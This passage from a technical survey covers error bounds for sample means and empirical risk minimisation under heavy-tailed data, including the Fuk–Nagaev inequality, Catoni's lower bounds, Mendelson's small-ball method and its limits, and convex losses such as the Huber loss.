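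For large x, the Student variable T with variance 1 has P(|T| > x) close to 0.42/x³. The mean of 1,000 draws of T is off by at least 0.3 when their sum is off by at least 300. By the principle, the probability of this is about 1.6 in 100,000. For normal draws with the same variance, it is about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

A bound from Nagaev (1979), restated in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023), limits the alternative. For a symmetric variable with variance 1, it implies

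P(sum ≥ x and no draw exceeds y) ≤ e^(x/y) (1 + xy/N)^(−x/y).

With N = 1,000, x = 1,000 and y = 200, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 Student draws is 1,000 or more is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, over 400 times larger. Nearly every sample whose mean is too high by 1 or more must therefore contain a draw above 200.

### A normal-like part and a polynomial part

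For moderate deviations the normal approximation still holds, so a complete bound needs both regimes. Fuk and Nagaev published one in 1971, the year of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's paper. In Nagaev's later version, for independent draws with mean 0, variance σ² and a finite moment of order p ≥ 2,

P(Z₁ + … + Z_N ≥ x) ≤ (1 + 2/p)^p · N E|Z|^p / x^p + exp( −2x² / ((p + 2)² e^p N σ²) ).

The proof sets a cut-off y = px/(p + 2). If the sum reaches x, either some draw exceeds y, or the sum reaches x using only draws below y. Markov's inequality bounds the first probability by N/y^p times the p-th moment of the draws above y. Nagaev's bound on truncated sums bounds the second by the exponential term plus the same moment expression for the draws below y. *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011) reproduces Nagaev's bound with its constants. The two moment terms add up to the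 polynomial part.

The exponential part has a poor constant, 0.004 for p = 3 compared with 1/2 for a normal variable. Later authors sharpened the constants and, according to *Concentration and moment inequalities for heavy-tailed random matrices* (2024), extended the inequality to dependent and vector-valued variables. They kept the polynomial part. *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) describes that part as the dominant term for large deviations, decaying at a rate set by the highest finite moment.

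Solving for the error of the mean at failure probability δ gives, up to constants that depend on p,

σ √(ln(1/δ)/N) + (E|Z|^p)^(1/p) / (N^(1 − 1/p) δ^(1/p)).

The first term depends only weakly on δ. The second, polynomial term exceeds it once δ falls below roughly N^(1 − p/2), ignoring logarithms and the size of the moments. With a finite fourth moment (p = 4), this happens at about δ = 1/N. With p = 2, the polynomial term matters at every δ and equals σ/√(Nδ), the error in Chebyshev's inequality.

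Some recent work on learning algorithms avoids the supremum over a class by measuring stability, the most that the loss of the fitted function can change when one sample point is replaced. For an algorithm with stability γ and losses between 0 and M, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, proved that the gap between risk and average loss is at most a constant times γ ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/N), and that no better bound holds in the worst case. This result requires a finite M. For unbounded losses, they cite a bound by Lei and colleagues (2026) that assumes only finite moments and is again the sum of an exponential and a polynomial part.

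### The worst case for a given variance

A small example shows that the error of a sample mean can be as large as the 1/√(Nδ) in Chebyshev's inequality. Let Z equal 1,000 or −1,000, each with probability one in two million, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1,000² × 10⁻⁶ = 1. In a sample of 1,000 draws, all values are 0 with probability about 0.999, and the sample mean is then exactly right. With probability about 0.001, one draw is non-zero and the sample mean is off by 1, which equals 1/√(Nδ) for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. The mean of 1,000 standard normal draws is off by more than 3.29/√1,000, or about 0.10, with the same probability.

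The mean squared error is 1/1,000 for both variables, so that criterion alone does not distinguish them. Catoni (2011), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, suggests that this criterion is partly why the weakness of the sample mean went unnoticed for so long. Under a variance bound, the normal distribution is already a worst case for mean squared error, so there seems to be no reason to improve on the mean.

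The example is an instance of the construction he used for a general lower bound. Given N, an error η and a variance v, he puts probability v/(2N²η²) on each of the values Nη and −Nη and the rest on 0. A single non-zero draw shifts the mean by exactly η. The probability of exactly one such draw is

(v/(Nη²)) (1 − v/(N²η²))^(N−1),

and Chebyshev's upper bound on the probability of an error of η or more is v/(Nη²). Solving for the error, Catoni finds that for every δ up to 1/e there is a distribution with variance v for which, with probability at least δ,

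|sample mean − true mean| ≥ √(v/(Nδ)) · (1 − eδ/N)^((N−1)/2).

The last factor is about 0.87 at δ = 0.1 and 0.99 at δ = 0.01, so Chebyshev's inequality can hardly be improved if only the variance is known.

| Failure probability δ | Normal | Student, 3 degrees of freedom | Chebyshev bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 32 |

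The table gives the error of the mean of 1,000 draws with variance 1. The Student column combines the normal approximation with the single-large-term principle. The Student variable behaves like a normal one down to about δ = 0.01, and its error is larger than the normal error only at smaller δ.

The table also shows a limit of the lower bound, which is that the worst distribution changes with N and δ. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the sample mean eventually behaves like a normal variable at a fixed δ, as Catoni acknowledges. The variable with values ±1,000 has finite moments of every order, and its mean would be well behaved with 100 million draws, because about 100 of them would be non-zero. The bound only rules out a better guarantee that holds for all distributions with variance v at a given sample size.

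Knowing a bound on the kurtosis κ, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, helps up to a point. Catoni shows that the error of the mean then behaves much as it would for normal data when δ is above about 1/N. For smaller δ, the error approaches √(v/N) · (κ/(Nδ))^(1/4), which agrees with the polynomial part of the Fuk–Nagaev bound for p = 4. His lower bound matches this up to a factor of 1.11 when κ is at least 3. The kurtosis bound helps little in the three-valued example because the kurtosis there is one million.

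To see whether such effects occur outside worst cases, he simulated mixtures of normal distributions and compared the sample mean with an estimator that gives distant observations less influence. In one experiment, 90% of the draws came from two narrow normal components and 10% from a component with standard deviation 30, which accounted for about 96% of the variance. Over 1,000 samples of 100 draws, the sample mean had larger errors at every probability level. With 1,000 draws per sample, the two estimators performed similarly on this distribution, but the mean still did worse on a mixture in which only 1% of the draws had standard deviation 30. At the 90% level, the alternative estimator's confidence interval could be more than 25% narrower. On a strongly skewed mixture, tuning the estimator for a very small δ made its small errors worse. On exactly normal data, the two estimators coincided.

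Catoni uses model selection to show why a δ as small as one in a million matters. Choosing 10 variables out of 100 gives about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate models. The simplest way to ensure that all their average losses are reliable together with probability 0.95 is to add up the failure probabilities, which leaves each average a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 1,000 observations and variance 1, the normal error at that level is 0.25, while Chebyshev's inequality allows an error of about 590,000. Adding up failure probabilities is pessimistic, because one outlier can spoil many averages in the same sample. Even so, ERM compares far more than one average, so it depends on the far tails of their distributions, where heavy-tailed data cause large errors.

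### Slower averages when the variance is infinite

If the variance is infinite, the error of the mean also shrinks more slowly with N. Suppose that E|Z − μ|^p is at most v for some p between 1 and 2, where μ is the mean. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ the sample mean exceeds μ by at most

(3v/δ)^(1/p) · N^(−(p−1)/p).

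The argument again separates one large draw from the rest. If the sample mean exceeds μ by η, then either some draw is at least Nη from μ, which has probability at most Nv/(Nη)^p, or the smaller deviations have a large sum. These smaller deviations have finite variance, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of the second case.

Halving the error takes four times as many observations when p = 2, eight times as many when p = 1.5, and 2,048 times as many when p = 1.1. Bubeck and colleagues show that the bound has the right order, using a variable that equals 2Nη with probability (2Nη)^(−p) and 0 otherwise. One non-zero draw lifts the sample mean to 2η, and the probability of at least one is about 1/(N^(p−1)(2η)^p). Replacing the sample mean with another estimator can reduce the dependence on 1/δ to a logarithm, but the error still falls with N at the same rate.

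The squared loss produces this case even for noise with finite variance, such as the Student variable T. Because T² has tail index 1.5, the average squared loss of f* approaches its expectation at a rate of only about N^(−1/3). The largest of 10,000 squared draws typically adds about 0.026 to an average whose expectation is 1, and the largest of 10 million still adds 0.0026.

### Averages of non-negative losses fall short only slowly

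One huge loss can raise the average far above its expectation, but no single loss can pull it far below, because losses are never negative. A large shortfall requires many draws to be smaller than expected, which has exponentially small probability.

In October 2026 Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, proved a general inequality of this type. Let g be an integrable function of N independent inputs, not necessarily identically distributed. For each k, let D_k be the gap between g and the largest value it can take when only input k varies. The theorem assumes that for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2, the sum over k of E(D_k^p | all inputs except k) is almost surely at most a finite constant V. Then, for every t > 0,

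P(g − E g ≥ t) ≤ exp( −((p − 1)/p) · t^(p/(p−1)) / V^(1/(p−1)) ).

To apply this to independent non-negative losses L₁, …, L_N, let g be minus their average L̄. Changing one loss can raise g by at most L_k/N, so V is at most M/N^(p−1), where M is the average of the moments E L_k^p. The result is

P(E L̄ − L̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp( −((p − 1)/p) · N t^(p/(p−1)) / M^(1/(p−1)) ).

Gholamali Aminian had proved this case for identically distributed losses earlier in 2026, and the new theorem recovers his result with the same constants. For p = 2, the bound is exp(−Nt²/(2M)), which is sub-Gaussian and requires only that the loss have a finite second moment. For smaller p, the variance may be infinite.

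The proof for averages starts from the inequality e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p, which holds for every u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2. Setting u = βL and taking expectations gives E e^(−βL) ≤ exp(−β E L + β^p E L^p/p). Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the shortfall then shows that the average falls t or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−Nβt + Nβ^p M/p). This bound is smallest when β = (t/M)^(1/(p−1)). The same argument cannot bound the probability that the average exceeds its mean by t, because E e^(βL) is infinite for a loss with a polynomial tail.

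For 10,000 squared Student errors, each with expectation 1 and infinite variance, the moment M at p = 1.3 is about 2.7. The inequality then guarantees that their average falls below 0.43 with probability at most 0.001. By the single-large-term principle, the average exceeds about 3.6 with probability 0.001.

The moment condition matters because an average can fall far below its expectation when most of the expectation comes from draws too rare to appear in the sample. If the noise is the variable with values ±1,000, the expected squared loss is 1, but the average over 1,000 draws is 0 in 99.9% of samples. This is consistent with the inequality because the squared loss has a second moment of one million, so for t = 1 and p = 2 the bound is e^(−0.0005), or 0.9995.

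Eshima and colleagues also give a version that holds for a whole countable class. It assumes identically distributed observations, non-negative losses whose p-th moments are at most M_p throughout the class, and a finite Rademacher average ℜ of the losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

risk ≤ average loss + 2ℜ + M_p^(1/p) · ( (p/(p − 1)) · ln(1/δ)/N )^((p−1)/p).

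The losses need not be bounded or Lipschitz. However, ℜ is computed from the losses themselves, without the contraction step, so extreme draws can make it large. The moment condition alone does not ensure that ℜ is finite or tends to zero.

For ERM, the one-sided inequality makes it unlikely that a function with a high risk has a very low average loss on the sample. One extreme draw can still raise the average loss of f* far above its risk. Much of that increase cancels in the excess loss, but the inequality does not apply directly to the excess loss because it can be negative. For the squared loss, however, the excess loss contains the term (f − f*)², which is never negative. Mendelson's small-ball condition, introduced in the following years, gives a lower bound on the average of that term without requiring it to concentrate.

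## Heavy-tailed function classes and the split of the excess loss, 2013–2014

In 2014 Mendelson presented *Learning without Concentration* at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). The paper bounds the error of least squares over a convex class, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members, as the class of all straight lines does. Neither the functions nor Y need to be bounded or light-tailed. Mendelson also wanted to fix a second weakness of the classical theory, whose bounds stay the same when the noise shrinks. Both improvements come from splitting the excess loss into two terms and placing a different requirement on each.

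### Two terms in the excess loss

The error of f on a point is f(X) − Y = (f − f*)(X) + ξ. Squaring it gives

(f(X) − Y)² = (f − f*)²(X) + 2ξ(f − f*)(X) + ξ².

The loss of f* on the same point is ξ², so the excess loss of f is

(f − f*)²(X) + 2ξ(f − f*)(X).

The first part is the quadratic term. The second is the multiplier term, in which the noise multiplies the difference between the two functions. (With the textbook convention ξ = Y − f*(X), the multiplier term has a minus sign. Mendelson's companion paper on general losses prints the minus sign in one formula although it defines ξ as here, but its later formulas have the plus.)

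The square of the noise has dropped out. However large ξ² is, it adds the same amount to the loss of every function, so it can dominate the average loss without moving the minimiser. This accounts for the example in which we added a point 100 above the line y = x to 100 points on that line. If y = x plays the part of f*, the new point has ξ = −100, and the excess loss of y = bx on it is

(b − 1)²x² − 200(b − 1)x.

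At x = 0 the multiplier term is zero for every b, so the fit did not change. At x = 1 and x = 10 the term is negative for every b above 1, so the slope rose.

The quadratic term is never negative, so an outlier can give another function a lower loss than f* only through the multiplier term. A leverage point with no noise, such as (1,000, 1,000), has only a quadratic term, which keeps the fit close to f*. The point (1,000, 0) has ξ = 1,000 and a multiplier term of 2,000,000(b − 1), which pulls the slope b almost to 0.

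On average, the multiplier term does not favour other functions either. Suppose E ξ(f − f*)(X) were negative for some f in a convex class. Moving a small fraction λ of the way from f* to f changes the risk by

2λ E ξ(f − f*)(X) + λ² E(f − f*)²(X),

which would be negative for small enough λ, although f* has the smallest risk in the class. So the expectation is zero or positive, and for the class of all linear functions it is exactly zero. If the sample average of the multiplier term is well below zero, the cause is a chance imbalance, and under heavy tails a single product ξᵢ(f − f*)(Xᵢ) may supply most of it.

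### Ruling out functions far from f*

ERM never selects a function with a positive average excess loss, so one can bound its error by showing that the average excess loss is positive for every function beyond some distance from f*.

Write ‖h‖ for the root mean square of h(X), so that ‖f − f*‖ is the distance between the two functions, and fix a number θ between 0 and 1. Mendelson uses two radii:

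- r_Q is the smallest radius such that, with high probability, every f with ‖f − f*‖ ≥ r_Q has (1/N) Σᵢ (f − f*)²(Xᵢ) ≥ θ‖f − f*‖².
- r_M is the smallest radius such that, with high probability, every f with ‖f − f*‖ ≥ r_M has |(1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f − f*)(Xᵢ) − E ξ(f − f*)(X)| < (θ/2)‖f − f*‖².

The first radius depends on the class and the distribution of the inputs, and on Y only through f*. The second also depends on the noise and, for losses other than the squared loss, on the slope ℓ′(ξ).

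The proof that the error is at most the larger radius takes three lines. Consider a sample on which both conditions hold, and a function f at least max(r_M, r_Q) from f*. Since E ξ(f − f*)(X) is not negative, twice the average of ξᵢ(f − f*)(Xᵢ) is greater than −θ‖f − f*‖². The average of the quadratic term is at least θ‖f − f*‖². Their sum is greater than zero, so f is not the minimiser, and

‖f̂ − f*‖ ≤ max(r_M, r_Q).

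Convexity means that both conditions need to be checked only for functions at a single distance r from f*. If f is at distance R > r, the segment from f* to f contains a function h at distance r, with h − f* = (r/R)(f − f*). Moving from h to f multiplies the quadratic term by (R/r)² but the multiplier term only by R/r. So if the quadratic term exceeds the multiplier term at h, it exceeds it by even more at f.

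### The small-ball condition

The quadratic term needs only a lower bound, and a single very large value cannot make that bound fail. Mendelson illustrates this with a variable Z for which |Z| = 2√N with probability 1/N² and |Z| = 1 otherwise. For samples of N = 1,000 points, about one sample in a thousand contains a point with |Z| of about 63. That point raises the sample average of Z² from 1 to about 5, well above E Z² = 1.004, but the average is at least 1 in every sample.

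In place of concentration, he assumes a small-ball condition. A variable Z satisfies it with constants κ > 0 and 0 < ε < 1 if

P(|Z| ≥ κ‖Z‖) ≥ ε.

This κ is not the kurtosis in Catoni's bounds. The condition limits how often Z can be close to zero, but it doesn't limit the upper tail. With κ = 1/2, the largest possible ε is about 0.62 for a normal variable and 0.45 for the Student variable with 3 degrees of freedom, so the heavy tail does little harm by this measure.

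A lower bound on the average then follows by counting. Among N draws of Z, the expected number with |Zᵢ| ≥ κ‖Z‖ is at least εN, and the chance that fewer than half that many occur is exponentially small in N. If at least εN/2 do occur, they alone give

(1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ² ≥ (κ²ε/2)‖Z‖².

By this bound, the average square of 1,000 Student draws of variance 1 exceeds 0.056 except with probability less than 10⁻⁴³. This is a weak lower bound, since the average square has expectation 1, but the exclusion argument works with any fixed θ above zero. For the same purpose, the one-sided inequality of Eshima and colleagues would need Z to have a finite moment of some order above 2, and its guarantee would depend on the size of that moment.

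Moment conditions are still a convenient way to check the small-ball condition. Suppose that (E|Z|^p)^(1/p) ≤ L‖Z‖ for some p > 2. Draws with |Z| < κ‖Z‖ contribute at most κ²‖Z‖² to E Z², so the other draws contribute at least (1 − κ²)‖Z‖². By Hölder's inequality, their contribution is at most L²‖Z‖² · P(|Z| ≥ κ‖Z‖)^(1−2/p). Rearranging gives the Paley–Zygmund inequality,

P(|Z| ≥ κ‖Z‖) ≥ ((1 − κ²)/L²)^(p/(p−2)).

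For a normal variable with p = 4 and κ = 1/2, this guarantees an ε of only 0.19, while the true value is 0.62, but it applies widely. Mendelson shows that if the inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded moment of some order above 2, then all linear functions satisfy the condition with constants that do not depend on the dimension. This covers Student inputs with 3 degrees of freedom.

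### From one function to a whole class

The analysis of ERM needs the lower bound to hold for all functions at once. Mendelson's proof counts the sample points at which |f − f*| is at least (κ/2)‖f − f*‖, using a ramp that rises from 0 at that level to 1 at κ‖f − f*‖. Each point adds between 0 and 1 to the count, so the classical tools of section three apply however heavy the tails of the functions are. Symmetrisation and contraction control the expected gap between the sample count and its expectation, and a bounded-differences inequality controls the fluctuation around that expected gap. The expected share of such points is at least ε. Subtracting at most ε/4 for the expected gap and at most ε/2 for the fluctuation leaves a share of at least ε/4.

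The first of these deductions requires a radius r for which

E sup |(1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ(f − f*)(Xᵢ)| ≤ (κε/32) r,

where the supremum runs over functions within r of f* and the εᵢ are random signs. For any such r, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ε²N/2), every f at distance r or more has an average quadratic term of at least (κ²ε/16)‖f − f*‖². With θ = κ²ε/16, r_Q is therefore at most r. Concentration has not disappeared, since the proof uses it for the counts. Mendelson explains his title as meaning that "learning is possible even when concentration is false".

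Tropp, in *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014), turned the argument into a three-step recipe and named it "Mendelson's Small Ball Method". Later papers extended the method to other settings. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) extends it to dependent observations, and *Stable Phase Retrieval* (2025) uses it to reconstruct signals from heavy-tailed measurements. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) applies it to models that build in physical laws.

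### The two radii in linear regression

Suppose the functions are linear in d uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The distance between two functions is then the length of the difference between their coefficient vectors. Suppose also that the noise is independent of the inputs, with mean 0 and variance σ².

For a difference v of length r, the average of ξᵢ⟨v, Xᵢ⟩ is at most r times the length of the vector (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢXᵢ. The mean square of that length is σ²d/N. By Markov's inequality, the length is at most σ√(d/(Nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition for r_M therefore holds once r exceeds

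(2σ/θ) √(d/(Nδ)),

and the squared error due to noise is of order σ²d/(Nδ). Lecué and Mendelson (2014), in *Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, proved a bound of this form, (16/(εκ²))² σ²d/(Nδ), for every linear class that satisfies the small-ball condition. Beyond that condition, they assume only a finite variance for the noise and its independence from the inputs.

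The quadratic condition, by contrast, holds at all distances or at none in a linear class, because doubling v multiplies both sides by four. The expected supremum above is at most r√(d/N), so r_Q is zero once N is at least (32/(κε))² d. With no noise, r_M is also zero and least squares recovers the coefficients exactly. If N is smaller than d, some non-zero v has ⟨v, Xᵢ⟩ = 0 at every sample point, and r_Q is infinite.

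The constants in these theorems are far too large for practical use. With normal inputs and κ = 1/2, the theorem starts to apply at (32/(κε))², or about 10,800, observations per input. Lecué and Mendelson's version requires 400²d/ε² observations, or about 420,000 per input. Least squares needs far fewer. Lecué and Mendelson say they made no real attempt to optimise constants because they were after the correct rate.

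The version space is the set of functions that agree with f* at every sample point, and r_Q bounds its size. Without noise, ERM can go wrong only by choosing a member of this set that is far from f*. Other methods can't avoid this problem either. Mendelson quotes a theorem from his earlier work with Lecué that for any procedure there is a target in the class for which, with probability at least one half, the error is at least a quarter of the version space's diameter.

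An example with bounded variables shows how much the classical theory loses by ignoring the noise level. Mendelson considers linear functions of d independent inputs, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most R, and noise of level σ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the classical bound on the squared error is R²/√N. His bound is the larger of R²/N, which comes from r_Q, and Rσ/√N, which comes from r_M. With d = 100,000, N = 10,000, R = 1 and σ = 0.01, the classical bound is 0.01 and his is 0.0001. He adds that no procedure can achieve a better rate than his in this problem.

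### Differences that do not show up in the sample

The small-ball condition fails, or holds only with a tiny ε, when two functions differ only on rare inputs. If f − f* is non-zero with probability 1/10,000, then about 90% of samples of 1,000 draws contain no point where the functions differ, and ERM cannot distinguish f from f* on those samples.

| Variable Z | ε for κ = 1/2 | Probability that \|Z\| stays below half its root mean square in all of 1,000 draws |
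|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.62 | about 10⁻⁴¹⁷ |
| Student, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.45 | about 10⁻²⁶⁰ |
| Non-zero with probability 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Non-zero with probability 1/10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

In the last two rows, Z has a fixed size whenever it is not zero, so the problem can occur even when Z is bounded by 1. Lecué and Mendelson illustrate this with a target Y that always equals 1 and functions that are constant on a few rare cells of the input space and zero elsewhere. In the simplest version, there is one cell, with probability 1/10,000, and the class consists of all multiples t of its indicator function. The best multiple is t = 1. If no sample point falls in the cell, every t has the same average loss, so t = 1,001 is an empirical minimiser, with an excess risk of 1,000²/10,000 = 100.

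That conclusion depends on an unlucky choice among tied minimisers. A rule that breaks ties in favour of small coefficients would choose t = 0, with an excess risk of 0.0001. Still, the definition of ERM alone gives no guarantee here, even though Y and the indicator are bounded.

### Poor constants for localised functions

Adrien Saumard (2016) raised a more practical objection in *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, which examined classes that statisticians use to estimate curves. The simplest is the histogram class, whose functions are constant on each of D equally likely cells. The indicator of one cell is non-zero with probability 1/D, so ε can be at most 1/D, and κ can be at most 1 because the class contains the constants. With these values, the bound of Lecué and Mendelson grows like D³/N, whereas earlier results had shown that the true excess risk for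 bounded noise is close to σ²D/N. Lecué and Mendelson's theorem also requires at least 1.6 × 10¹¹ observations when D = 100.

The sample only needs to be large enough to put points in every cell. With 100 cells and 1,000 draws, each cell receives 10 points on average, and the probability that at least one cell stays empty is below half a per cent. The small-ball argument does not show this because it requires a fixed share of the sample to reveal each difference, while for histograms a few points are enough.

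Saumard found the same D³/N for piecewise polynomials and for wavelets, which are short oscillating functions at many positions and scales. The Fourier basis was more surprising because sines and cosines spread over the whole interval, but their sums can still form a narrow peak. This limits ε to order D^(−3/4), so the resulting rate is D^(5/2)/N at best. Lerasle's *Lecture Notes* (2019) on robust learning call the general difficulty "Saumard's problem".

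Saumard criticises the proof technique, since ERM itself does well on these classes. He also repaired the argument for the Fourier basis. If the regression function satisfies a mild smoothness condition, it is enough to consider selected directions in which the small-ball constants do not deteriorate. This recovers the rate D/N even when the noise has only a finite variance.

Mendelson (2017) gave a broader answer in *Extending the small-ball method*, where he acknowledges that bounded classes need not satisfy a useful small-ball condition. For a function h with values 0 and 1, ε may be as small as ‖h‖². He replaces the condition with a "stable lower bound", which requires that, with high probability, the average of h² stay close to ‖h‖² or above it even after one deletes the ℓ sample points where h² is largest. The number ℓ and the probability may depend on the function and the sample size,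 so a bounded function that is rarely nonzero qualifies once the sample is large enough to include several points where it is nonzero. For histograms, a function's largest value is at most √D times its root mean square. With this inequality, his theorem gives a quadratic bound with a fixed θ when N exceeds a constant times D², which is still a stricter requirement than necessary, and the calculation of r_M then yields the rate D/N.

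Another limit concerns the step from single functions to the whole class. The Rademacher average in Mendelson's theorem depends on the distribution of the inputs, which may be unknown. At COLT 2015, Banerjee and colleagues asked whether the Gaussian width, which measures the size of a set of directions using normal inputs, could replace it under the small-ball condition alone. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Restricted Eigenvalues Beyond Gaussian Width* that this is impossible in general.

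In their first counterexample, each draw belongs to one of m equally likely types. For every choice of half the types, there is a direction u with ⟨u, X⟩ = 0 on exactly those types. Any single direction is easy to detect, since |⟨u, X⟩| reaches a fixed level with probability at least one third. But N draws include at most N types, so if N is at most m/2, some direction has ⟨u, X⟩ = 0 at every sample point. With m = 2,000, this happens in every sample of 1,000 draws. The Gaussian width of the set of directions stays below 1.6 however large m is, because the directions lie very close together.

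Mendelson's theorem does not apply to these inputs because their Rademacher average is too large, so there is no conflict with it. Fu and colleagues also identify a measure of size that does work, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V of the events "|⟨u, X⟩| is at least the required level". A sample of order (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough, and for fixed V and small ε, no smaller order is enough in the worst case.

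### Sparse recovery and the moments of single inputs

A lower bound on the quadratic term is not quite enough for sparse recovery. The problem is to find an unknown coefficient vector x₀, with at most s of its d entries non-zero, from N exact measurements ⟨Xᵢ, x₀⟩, where N is much smaller than d. Finding the solution with the fewest non-zero entries is computationally intractable in general. Basis pursuit instead chooses, among the vectors that reproduce the measurements, one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. With normal inputs, it succeeds when N is of order s ln(ed/s), and no inputs allow a smaller order.

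Lecué and Mendelson (2014), in *Sparse recovery under weak moment assumptions*, showed that the same order holds with much heavier tails. They assume a small-ball condition for s-sparse vectors, and that each input's moments grow no faster than a power of their order, up to an order proportional to ln d. Higher moments may be infinite. Earlier proofs needed upper and lower bounds for all sparse vectors. Their proof still needs the lower bound for all sparse vectors, but it needs an upper bound only for the d single inputs.

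The moment condition is needed for that remaining upper bound. Suppose one input takes an enormous value in a few measurements. A tiny coefficient on it then has a large effect on those measurements, so basis pursuit can use it to reproduce the effect of the true coefficient there while adding little to the sum of absolute values. With enough such inputs, a combination of wrong coefficients has a smaller sum than the true coefficients.

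Lecué and Mendelson constructed inputs for which basis pursuit, given N of order ln d measurements, fails with probability at least one half to recover a vector with a single non-zero entry. These inputs satisfy the small-ball condition, and their moments behave like those of a normal variable up to an order of about ln d/ln ln d, just short of the order that suffices for recovery. If the moments are controlled only up to order 4, basis pursuit can need at least about (d/ln d)^(1/4) measurements to recover such a vector. The intractable search for the sparsest solution still succeeds with about s ln(ed/s) measurements, where s is the number of non-zero entries, and requires only that ⟨X, v⟩ be non-zero with a fixed probability for every sparse v. The sample therefore contains enough information for recovery, and heavy-tailed inputs cause the failure here through the convex substitute for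 the search.

### Products of noise and inputs

When there is noise, the harm from outliers depends on the product ξ(f − f*)(X), and neither tail alone determines how heavy that product is. For lines through the origin with f*(x) = b*x, minimising the average excess loss gives

b̂ − b* = − Σᵢ ξᵢXᵢ / Σᵢ Xᵢ².

The numerator comes from the multiplier term and the denominator from the quadratic term.

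Let the input X and the noise ξ both have mean 0, variance 1 and tail index 3. If they are independent, then E(ξX)² = E ξ² · E X² = 1. The product has finite variance because an extreme input seldom coincides with extreme noise. Now suppose instead that ξ = sX, where s is an independent random sign. The noise is still uncorrelated with the input, and each variable has the same mean, variance and tail index as before. But |ξX| = X², which has tail index 1.5, so the product has infinite variance.

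With Student inputs, the average of the independent products has a typical size of 0.01 for N = 10,000 and about 0.0003 for N = 10 million. When the noise depends on the input, the largest product alone typically contributes more, 0.026 and 0.0026, the same as the largest squared Student draw earlier. Such dependence can arise when measurement errors grow with the measured quantity, or when someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

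Lecué and Mendelson's theorems require only two finite moments of the noise when it is independent of the inputs. For dependent noise, they bound E ξ²|X|² by √(E ξ⁴) · √(E|X|⁴), which requires finite fourth moments of both the noise and the inputs. These moments are infinite when the tail index is 3, so the theorems do not establish how fast the error falls in that case. Later work on dependent noise studied this question.

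Even when the noise is independent of the inputs and the inputs are normal, least squares cannot avoid the factor 1/δ in the bound σ²d/(Nδ) if the noise is assumed only to have finite variance. Lecué and Mendelson prove this with noise like the earlier variable that takes the values 0 and ±1,000. With d = 10 normal inputs and N = 1,000, the noise is zero at every sample point in 99.9% of samples, and least squares recovers the coefficients exactly. In nearly all the other samples, the noise is non-zero at one point i. The vector (1/N) Σ ξX then equals Xᵢ or −Xᵢ, so the fitted coefficients are off by about the length of Xᵢ, which gives a squared error of about 10, compared with about 0.01 for normal noise of the same variance.

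## Matching the loss to the noise level, 2014–2020

Avoiding the factor 1/δ in the least-squares bound requires a different loss or a different procedure. Mendelson's companion paper on general losses (preprint October 2014, journal version 2018) shows that a convex loss can remove much of the harm from heavy-tailed noise if the shape of the loss fits the noise level σ, the root mean square of ξ.

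### What makes an outlier harmful

According to Mendelson, heavy tails and a fast-growing loss together cause problems when a sizeable share of the errors falls outside the expected range, from −cσ to cσ for some constant c. With light tails, so few errors fall outside this range that almost any loss works.

The best convex choice is a loss that is linear outside this range, because a constant pull is the weakest that convexity allows on far points. Inside the range the loss has to curve, because the proof that ERM stays close to f* relies on curvature at the ordinary points there. The absolute loss lacks this curvature, since it is linear on either side of zero.

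### The split for a general loss

A Taylor expansion around ξ extends the split of the excess loss to any convex loss with a second derivative:

ℓ(f(X) − Y) − ℓ(ξ) = ℓ′(ξ)(f − f*)(X) + ½ ℓ″(Z)(f − f*)²(X),

where Z lies somewhere between ξ and f(X) − Y. For the squared loss, ℓ′(ξ) = 2ξ and ℓ″ = 2, which gives the earlier formula. The Huber loss has no second derivative at ±γ, so Mendelson defines the quadratic term as whatever remains after subtracting the multiplier term. Convexity ensures that this remainder is never negative.

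Suppose γ = 1 and f raises the error on some point by 1. If ξ = 0, the Huber loss rises from 0 to 0.5, and the whole increase is quadratic. If ξ = 5, the loss rises by exactly 1, all of it from the multiplier term. A point with noise this large has bounded influence on the fit, but it adds nothing to the quadratic term that keeps the fit near f*.

The proof therefore needs enough sample points where the loss has positive curvature. The small-ball condition ensures that |f − f*| is of the order of its root mean square on a fixed share of the sample. Chebyshev's inequality ensures that the noise ξ is many times larger than σ on only a small share. Removing the second group from the first leaves a fixed share of points where |f − f*| is still of that order and |ξ| is at most a constant times σ. On those points Z is at most a constant times σ + ‖f − f*‖, and the smallest value of ℓ″ up to that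 level bounds the quadratic term from below.

This would still require curvature far out for functions far from f*. Mendelson removes that requirement with the same scaling argument as for the squared loss, although when the distance from f* grows by a factor of λ, the quadratic term may now grow only by λ rounded down. If the quadratic term dominates by a comfortable margin at a distance of about σ, it also dominates at every greater distance. Curvature is then needed only up to the larger of the radius r_Q and a constant times σ.

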